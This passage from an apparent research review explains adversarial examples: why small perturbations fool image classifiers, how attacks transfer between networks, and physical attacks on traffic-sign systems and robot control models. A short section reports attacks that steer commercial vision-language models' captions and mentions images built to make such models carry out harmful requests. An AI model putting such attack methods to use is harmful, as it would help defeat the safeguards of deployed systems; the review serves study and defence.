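For the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, $B$ was between 0.9 and 1.3, so doubling a small budget roughly doubles the errors. This held for linear classifiers, hundreds of small digit networks, large ImageNet networks and adversarially trained ones, and even for the training images of a network that had memorised random labels. On ImageNet, a budget of 0.2 on the 0 to 255 scale, a fifth of one brightness level, raised the error by 10 to 25 percentage points in every network tested.

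To explain the power law, they treat the logits as linear for small changes. If the top logit leads the second by $\Delta$, and the attack closes the gap by $s$ per unit of change, the attack succeeds at about

$$\hat\epsilon\approx\frac{\Delta}{s}$$

In over 95 per cent of successful one-step attacks with budgets below 50, the class with the second-highest score was the first to overtake the original class. If $s$ is about the same for all images, the error rate at a small budget is the share of images whose gap is below $s\epsilon$.

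That share grows in proportion to $\epsilon$ as long as gaps near zero are about as common as slightly larger ones. Cubuk and colleagues prove that they are if the logits are independent random numbers with the same distribution. If ten such logits are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20, the two highest are within 0.1 of each other in 4.9 per cent of cases and within 0.2 in 9.6 per cent, about twice as many. For the highest and the third-highest, the figures are 0.11 and 0.43 per cent, about four times as many, because two logits have to fall within that distance of the highest. The logits of real networks aren't independent, but the gaps between the highest and second-highest still followed the predicted pattern closely near zero.

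Cubuk and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are common because networks are inherently uncertain about many images, not because of depth or high-dimensional data. Their evidence explains the shape of the curve much better than its height. The height depends on $s$, which grows with the input gradients. A network with the same gaps but gradients a hundred times smaller would follow the same power law, but attacks on it would need budgets a hundred times larger. Near ties explain which images a network misclassifies first, but at 8/255 an undefended network also misclassifies images where the top class has a wide lead.

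They tried to widen the gaps by adding a penalty for uncertain outputs to the training loss. Networks trained this way had fewer near ties and resisted white-box attacks better, in one case with no loss of ordinary accuracy. But resistance to black-box attacks did not improve significantly, so part of the white-box gain may have come from larger logits. These increase $\Delta$ and $s$ equally and weaken the gradients the attacker follows, as defensive distillation does.

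### The dimpled manifold

Adi Shamir, who led the 2019 work on changing a few inputs, later proposed an account of where the decision boundary runs. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) starts from the common view that natural images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

All real images can be pictured as points on a horizontal sheet in the middle of a box, with clusters of cats and clusters of dogs scattered over it. Shamir and colleagues argue that the decision boundary runs almost along the sheet, with shallow dimples that take it just below the cats and just above the dogs, rather than forming the vertical walls between clusters that one might expect. On this account, an attacker can push a cat across the boundary with a tiny vertical step, even if the nearest dog is far away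 on the sheet. The vast regions above and below the sheet contain images that the network classifies as cats or dogs but that look like neither.

They expect training to proceed in two phases. In the first, the boundary starts in a random position, and each correction at a misclassified image pulls it towards the sheet. In the second, the boundary stays close to the sheet, and further training bends it around the individual clusters. This bending is easier if the network's output changes steeply in the vertical direction, because the dimples can then be shallow, and the training loss doesn't penalize such steep changes.

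In two and three dimensions, they could train small networks and watch both phases. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they measured the average distance from test images to the boundary. It fell quickly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. That agrees with the account, although the boundary was already close to the images before training, as the theorems on random weights would predict.

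To test this explanation on real images, they trained autoencoders, which compress an image to a short code and rebuild it. Changing the code slightly shows the directions in which the rebuilt image can vary, and they used these to estimate the sheet's directions near each image. They then compared ordinary $L_2$ attacks with attacks that had to stay within those directions and attacks that had to avoid them.

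| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values per image | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Dimensions of the estimated sheet | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Length of an ordinary adversarial change, divided by its part along the sheet | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| The same ratio expected for a random direction | 7 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Change needed when confined to the sheet's directions | 364% | 623% | 570% |
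| Change needed when barred from them | 103% | 101% | 102% |

The last two rows compare the length of the attacker's change with that of an unrestricted attack. The change is barely longer when the attacker can't use the sheet's directions, and about four to six times as long when the attacker can use only those directions.

These figures are weaker support than they appear, because a random set of directions would give similar ones. If a network is nearly linear and its gradient has no relation to the sheet, confining the attack to $k$ of $n$ directions makes the change $\sqrt{n/k}$ times as long, which is 700, 490 and 650 per cent of the unrestricted length for the three datasets. Barring those directions raises it to 101 or 102 per cent. CIFAR-10 is the only dataset where the adversarial changes lie along the sheet less than a random change would. On MNIST, they lie along it about twice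 as much as a random change would. The experiment therefore shows that an undefended network isn't especially sensitive to the directions in which real images vary, but it provides little evidence that the network is more sensitive to the others.

The estimate of the sheet is also rough. Shamir and colleagues trained each colour autoencoder on only two classes. For CIFAR-10, they report an average distance of 7.88 between an image and its rebuilt version, while the ordinary attack needs a change of about 0.3. (The squared error they also report would imply a distance of about 0.55, still larger than the attack's change.) The directions they call "along the sheet" may therefore be wrong at the scale of the attack.

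The pictures are more persuasive, because changes along the estimated sheet resemble what a person would do. Turning an 8 into a 2 blackens parts of both loops, and turning a plane into a ship makes the grass blue. The rest of the change, which has nearly all of the effect on the network, looks like noise. Shamir and colleagues suggest that this part corresponds to non-robust features, so the two accounts describe the same thing in different terms. They think adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples. This lengthens the vertical route to the boundary, so more of the best attack runs along the sheet, which would explain why attacks on robust networks look more like the target class.

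### Robust accuracy on RobustBench

All of these accounts predict that a network trained to resist attacks can do much better than an undefended one, and progress on CIFAR-10 confirms this. In 2017, the network of Madry and colleagues classified 50.0 per cent of test images correctly under projected gradient descent at 8/255, and the best architecture Cubuk and colleagues found by automated search reached 50.1 per cent. The 2023 network that produced recognisable horses and deer reaches 71.07 per cent on RobustBench under AutoAttack, a stronger attack.

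Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reported robust accuracy of about 74 per cent in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), roughly 3 points above the previous best. They measured how it grows with network size, training data and computation, and predicted that it will level off near 90 per cent. From a small test with people, they estimated that human accuracy would level off at about the same point, because some attacked thumbnails no longer clearly show the original object. So 100 per cent may be the wrong target for this dataset and attack budget, even for a perfect classifier.

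### Adversarial images shown to people

Three experiments tested whether changes that researchers computed with neural networks really leave people's judgement unaffected.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested people under time pressure in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They gave a group of ImageNet networks a first layer that imitates the blurring in the human eye, then computed changes to pictures that fooled the whole group at once. Participants saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a masking pattern, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes on the adversarial pictures than on controls with the same change flipped upside down, which degrades the picture just as much without pushing it towards the other class. The budget was 32/255, four times the usual one, and the result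 concerns only what people see at a glance.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph, one pushed towards "cat" and the other towards a different class, and asked which looked more like a cat. The photograph itself might show neither. People chose the same version as the networks would more often than expected by chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 of the 255 steps, which suggests that the changes meant something to people too. The effect was small, and it only biased a forced choice. Participants did not start seeing a cat.

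How much a change affects human perception depends heavily on which network computes it. In *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo compared undefended with adversarially trained networks. Changes computed with undefended networks hardly affected what people reported seeing. Changes of the same size computed with adversarially trained networks often made people report a different category, which the researchers could choose. The $L_2$ distances were up to 30 on full-size images, or an average change of up to about 20/255 per value. That is two and a half times the usual budget, but far less than the difference between two unrelated photographs.

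These results rule out the strong claim that adversarial changes are meaningless to people. Some of the patterns that networks respond to also influence human vision slightly, which fits Ilyas and colleagues' view that many of these patterns are real features of the data. The results show equally clearly that people and undefended networks differ, since a change that switches a network's answer to a wrong one with high confidence shifts human choices slightly or not at all. The gradients of robust networks seem to follow patterns people rely on, which would also explain why Salvatore's sampler could draw a horse with them.

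Human vision shows that a visual system can recognise objects well and withstand the changes that defeat undefended networks at 8/255, so a theorem that makes those failures inevitable for every classifier cannot hold for natural images. But nobody can compute an input gradient for a human brain, and all the attacks on people so far were transferred from networks. These attacks became much stronger when the networks resembled human vision more closely. People may therefore be easier to fool than current tests suggest, and their robust accuracy under an attack designed for them is unknown.

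## Attacks that carry over to other networks and to systems in use

An attacker who targets a company's network, much like the researchers who tried to fool people, can't compute the input gradient and often can't see the output layer. The attacker therefore needs another way to find a change that works.

### Substitutes, scores and labels

A common attack uses a substitute network. The attacker trains or downloads a network that does a similar job to the target, runs an ordinary gradient attack on it and submits the resulting image to the target. This needs no feedback from the target, but it works only if the two networks make the same mistakes.

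An attacker can instead query the target and use its outputs. If the target returns confidences, the attacker can estimate the gradient from them, as ZOO does. If it returns only a label, most small changes to the input leave the output the same, so the attacker has to search for the decision boundary. For instance, the attacker could blend the cat photograph with a picture that the target already labels "fox". The label switches somewhere between the two, and ten queries, each halving the interval, locate that point to within a thousandth of the distance between them. The attacker then looks for nearby images that are closer to the cat photograph but still get the label "fox".

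Searching over every pixel can take millions of queries when the attacker wants a chosen class, according to *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022). The paper's method combines the two approaches. It attacks several substitutes at once by minimising a weighted sum of their losses, and uses the target's answers only to adjust the weights. With 20 substitutes, the search has 20 unknowns, compared with 150,528 values in a typical ImageNet picture. On several ImageNet networks, the method reached the chosen class over 90 per cent of the time with about three queries per image. On a commercial image-recognition service, it caused some error on 91 per cent of images with an average of 2.9 queries. The success of such a small search strongly suggests that the target shares many weaknesses with the substitutes.

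### Shared errors on handwritten digits

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues tested whether networks make the same errors even when they share no training images. They split the MNIST training digits into two halves of 30,000. They trained networks A and B, which had layers of different widths, on one half, and network C, which had the same design as A, on the other. They then computed the smallest changes to the test digits that fooled each network, and also enlarged those changes, raising the root-mean-square change per pixel from about 0.06 to 0.1.

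| Made for | Tested on | Training images | Errors, smallest changes | Errors, enlarged changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Same half | 26.2% | 98% |
| B | A | Same half | 6.25% | 96% |
| A | C | Different halves | 5.9% | 43% |
| B | C | Different halves | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | A | Different halves | 8.2% | 27% |
| C | B | Different halves | 8.2% | 50% |

Random noise of either size caused errors on less than 3 per cent of the digits. The smallest changes only just cross the boundary of the network they were made for, which probably explains why few of them fool another network.

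The enlarged changes made for A fooled B, which had a different design but the same training images, far more often than they fooled C, which had A's design but different training images. Part of the vulnerability therefore seems to come from the particular training images, as overfitting would predict. But the enlarged changes also caused error rates of 22 to 50 per cent when transferred between networks with no training images in common, which overfitting can't easily explain.

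A second experiment used six different classifiers. A linear classifier with heavy weight decay misread 21.1 per cent of the examples made for a small two-layer network, but it also misread 21.2 per cent of the unaltered digits, so its errors are not evidence that the attack carried over. Attacks in the other direction did carry over. Examples made for the linear classifier, with a larger distortion of 0.14, fooled two different two-layer networks almost half the time.

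Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether different networks also give the same wrong answer. Their linear argument suggested that this should happen, because deep networks trained on the same task would all resemble the linear classifier for that task. They made adversarial digits on a deep maxout network, kept the ones it misclassified, and ran them through a softmax classifier with no hidden layer and an RBF network. The softmax classifier gave the same wrong class as the maxout network for 54.6 per cent of these digits, and the RBF network did so for 16.0 per cent.

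Much of that gap is because the RBF network made fewer errors on these digits. When both networks being compared were wrong, the softmax classifier gave the same digit as the maxout network 84.6 per cent of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3 per cent of the time. If errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, agreement would be about 11 per cent. But some digits, such as 4 and 9, are easy to confuse, so the true chance level must be higher. The difference between 84.6 and 54.3 per cent is better evidence for the linear account than either figure alone. Goodfellow and colleagues claim only that linear behaviour explains a significant proportion of the shared errors.

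### What transfer suggests about the causes

Transfer suggests that the networks have something in common. If adversarial examples depended only on chance features of one network, such as its random starting weights, we wouldn't expect other networks to fail on the same images, let alone assign them the same wrong class. The theorems on high-dimensional data don't explain transfer by themselves, because two classifiers could each have errors close to every image without sharing any of them.

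Ilyas and colleagues think that the networks share non-robust features. They trained five architectures on the relabelled images from their earlier experiment, in which only faint changes made for a ResNet-50 linked each picture to its label. The better an architecture did on ordinary test images after this training, the more often examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled a normally trained network of the same architecture. We would expect this if both results depend on learning the same fragile patterns. However, it is a correlation across five architectures, and some may simply resemble a ResNet-50 more in every respect. Nakkiran designed adversarial examples not to transfer, and a new network trained on them learned almost nothing useful, which supports the same link.

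The networks appear to respond to inputs in similar ways, even though they arrange information differently internally. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) starts with a network that computes an output $w\cdot\phi(x)$ from its inner activations $\phi(x)$. A second network that rotates all the activations, and $w$ to match, responds identically to any change in the pixels. But if an attacker adds the same change directly to the activations of both networks, the effects differ. For a random rotation and $H$ activations, the ratio of the second network's effect to the first's averages zero and is typically about $1/\sqrt{H}$ in size. With 512 activations that is about 4 per cent, and half the time the change pushes the second network's output in the opposite direction.

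They found the same contrast in ten ResNet18 networks that differed only in their random seed. A single change to the pixels, computed to push 20 CIFAR-10 images of one class into another, worked about as well on new networks as on the ones used to compute it, or slightly less well. Changes to inner layers fooled the original networks but rarely the new ones, though changes to the first layer transferred to some extent. The budgets were well above 8/255, so these results don't show much about how often very faint changes transfer. They show that networks can share weaknesses without sharing an internal layout. In Stevinson's toy classifiers, however, the layout matters when it changes how the network responds to inputs.

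### Why a chosen class carries over less well

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested five undefended ImageNet networks on 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. Examples made to cause any error in one network also fooled another 61 to 95 per cent of the time, but examples made to produce a chosen class produced that class in the second network only 0 to 4 per cent of the time.

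Targeted attacks carry over less often than untargeted ones partly because an untargeted attack on ImageNet has 999 acceptable answers and a targeted attack has one. Suppose a second network gives the cat photograph the usual logits of (4, 2, 1) for cat, dog and fox. A change made on another network to produce "fox" might lower the cat logit here by 2.5, raise dog by 0.5 and raise fox by 1.2. The logits become (1.5, 2.5, 2.2), so the second network classifies the photograph as "dog". The attack has caused an error but missed its target, even though it raised the fox logit most. Weng and colleagues seek a larger lead for the target on the first network, which leaves more room for such differences between networks.

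Liu and colleagues also mapped the labels that the five networks assigned to images around one photograph of an anemone fish, on a plane defined by the gradient of one network and a random direction. The correctly labelled regions had similar outlines in all five networks. Beyond those regions, the labels differed even between networks of similar design. No network assigned more than 21 of the thousand labels anywhere on the plane, so most target labels did not appear there. These maps cover a single image, but they fit the success rates well.

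Attacking the average of four networks' confidences improved the results considerably. A fifth network, which the attack had not used, gave the chosen class for 11 to 46 per cent of the images. When the attack aimed only to cause an error, the fifth network classified at most 6 per cent of the images correctly. An attack on several networks at once can't rely on the peculiarities of one, so it must use changes that affect them all.

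The transferable examples made on single networks differed from the originals by an average of about 23 brightness steps out of 255, and the targeted ones made on four networks by about 30. Much smaller changes, of fewer than two steps, fooled the network they were made for but did not transfer well. Liu and colleagues also found that the input gradients of different networks are nearly perpendicular. This is evidence against the simplest version of the linear account, in which every network shares the same weak direction.

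However, an attack may transfer even if the two networks' gradients overlap only slightly. If two nearly linear networks have gradients of equal length with a cosine of 0.1 between them, a change along the first gradient has to be ten times as long to have the same effect on the second network. The changes that fooled AlexNet in 2013 averaged less than two brightness steps, so changes ten times as large would still average below 23 steps. Transfer is therefore good evidence that networks share some weaknesses, but weaker evidence about what makes the smallest changes work.

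Chosen outputs now transfer more often to commercial models that describe images. In tests reported in *DarkLLM* (2026), an existing method called M-Attack, which computes a separate change for each image, steered the caption towards chosen content in 65 per cent of attempts on GPT-4o, 34 per cent on GPT-5-mini, 53 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42 per cent on Gemini 3 Flash. These rates aren't comparable with Liu's, because a caption can partly match its target, while a classifier has to pick one label out of a thousand. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that simple transfer works less well on commercial models than on open ones, because the commercial models differ more from the substitutes. It also reports that attackers can partly offset this by using several substitutes and varying the image during the search.

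Open models also differ widely in how often targeted attacks on them succeed. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports targeted success rates above 45 per cent for Granite-Vision at larger budgets, but only about 2 per cent for Phi-3.5-Vision at every budget. Phi-3.5-Vision may be robust, or this attack may just be poorly suited to it.

Other images are designed to make such a model carry out a harmful request, and two earlier teams found that these did not transfer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the language part of many of these models receives an image as a change to its inner activations, which each model arranges in its own way. They did get such images to transfer between models whose activations were closely aligned.

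### Printed images, road signs and cars

An attack through a camera also has to work despite printing and changes in lighting, distance and angle. Kurakin and colleagues showed in 2016 that some adversarial photographs still fool a classifier when printed and photographed again. Later researchers averaged the attack objective over many simulated views, so that the change would work from most of them. Many also replaced faint changes with a patch or sticker, which alters a small area strongly. People can see a patch, so its success is weaker evidence about why invisible changes work.

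Road signs became the standard test. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, using printed signs in real driving. Most other studies tested only academic networks, often in favourable conditions. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested printed signs photographed from several distances and angles. They fooled the network they were made for close to 80 per cent of the time, but had limited success against other networks. The signs were printed on A4 paper, so they were much smaller than real ones.

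Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on four commercial vehicle models. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from the cars, using patches developed on public substitute networks. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, substitute and vehicle, 28 had no effect and the other two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers.

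Part of the explanation is a memory outside the neural network, which retains a recognised sign until the car has driven past it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car might recognise it, while one who wants the car to see a false sign needs to succeed only once. Over 20 independent moments, an attack with a 90 per cent chance of hiding the sign at each moment has a 12 per cent chance of hiding it throughout the approach. An attack with a 10 per cent chance of producing a false sign at each moment has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Wang and colleagues calculate that some attacks with reported success rates of 50 to 90 per cent would succeed at most 6.6 per cent of the time against a system with this memory, even with white-box access to the network.

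This asymmetry may help explain why *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a much higher success rate, 97 per cent, against two commercial systems. The team drove each car past the altered signs ten times per scenario on a sunny afternoon, and counted a success whenever the dashboard showed the false sign. The test covered only two systems in good weather, and the attacks also differed from those in Wang's study.

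### Patches that disrupt robots

Physical tests increasingly involve robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The attacker wants the robot to make a particular movement or to fail its task.

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) gives the clearest real-robot figures, because it reports 50 runs with the attack and 50 without for each of two tasks. Success at putting a bottle into a pot fell from 72 to 12 per cent, and success at moving a toy tiger between bowls from 58 to 8 per cent. The attacker needed some information from inside the model and the start of the robot's movement, so this was not a black-box attack. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a patch made without access to the robot's own model caused every attempt to fail, but the trial was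 small and covered only three tasks. The paper also notes that smoothing the robot's movements can partly correct a disturbed decision, which makes physical transfer harder.

These robots often fail without any attack, so failure rates under attack need a baseline. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports black-box success rates of 86.0 per cent with simulated patches and 79.3 per cent with physical ones against OpenVLA, an open robot model, on a standard set of tasks. But the model failed 23.5 per cent of the time with no patch and 39.5 per cent with an ordinary patch, so computing the pattern added roughly 40 to 47 percentage points over an ordinary patch. The team also demonstrated a targeted attack on a real robot arm. When the patch came into view, the arm moved to the attacker's chosen position and stopped. It resumed its task when someone removed the patch.

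In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), an adversarial object lowered the success rate by 14.3 to 18.6 per cent when one camera could see it, and by 31.2 to 39.9 per cent when three could. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) describes a reusable patch whose position selects the object that the robot will mishandle, so the attacker doesn't have to compute a new pattern for each object.

### Attacks observed in use

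Researchers staged all of these attacks, including those on commercial products. There are few documented cases of anyone using computed adversarial examples to cause real harm. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, who studied the gap between research and practice, could not identify an attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites their finding that there is no concrete evidence of attackers using gradients in a real intrusion.

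Lists of "real-world" cases can give a different impression. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews such cases, mostly from the public collection MITRE ATLAS. A recurring problem is that academics carried out the attack without malice, sometimes against a live product, and it is unclear who else would want to do it.

Published attacks can also assume access that a real attacker would struggle to get. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, examine an attack in which a hospital employee hides improper access to patient records from a detector. The version with partial knowledge assumes the employee knows 30 per cent of a week's log, or about 24,700 entries. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know roughly 140 entries. Eykholt and colleagues add that many attacks need queries so unlike normal use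 that simple monitoring could stop some attacks before they succeed.

Real attackers evade classifiers, as spammers did two decades ago by rewording their e-mails, but they often have easier methods than computing a gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) concedes that an attacker might try random changes and keep the ones that work. The lack of documented cases doesn't prove that real attackers never use gradients, since a successful evasion may go unnoticed, and a company that discovers one may not publish it.
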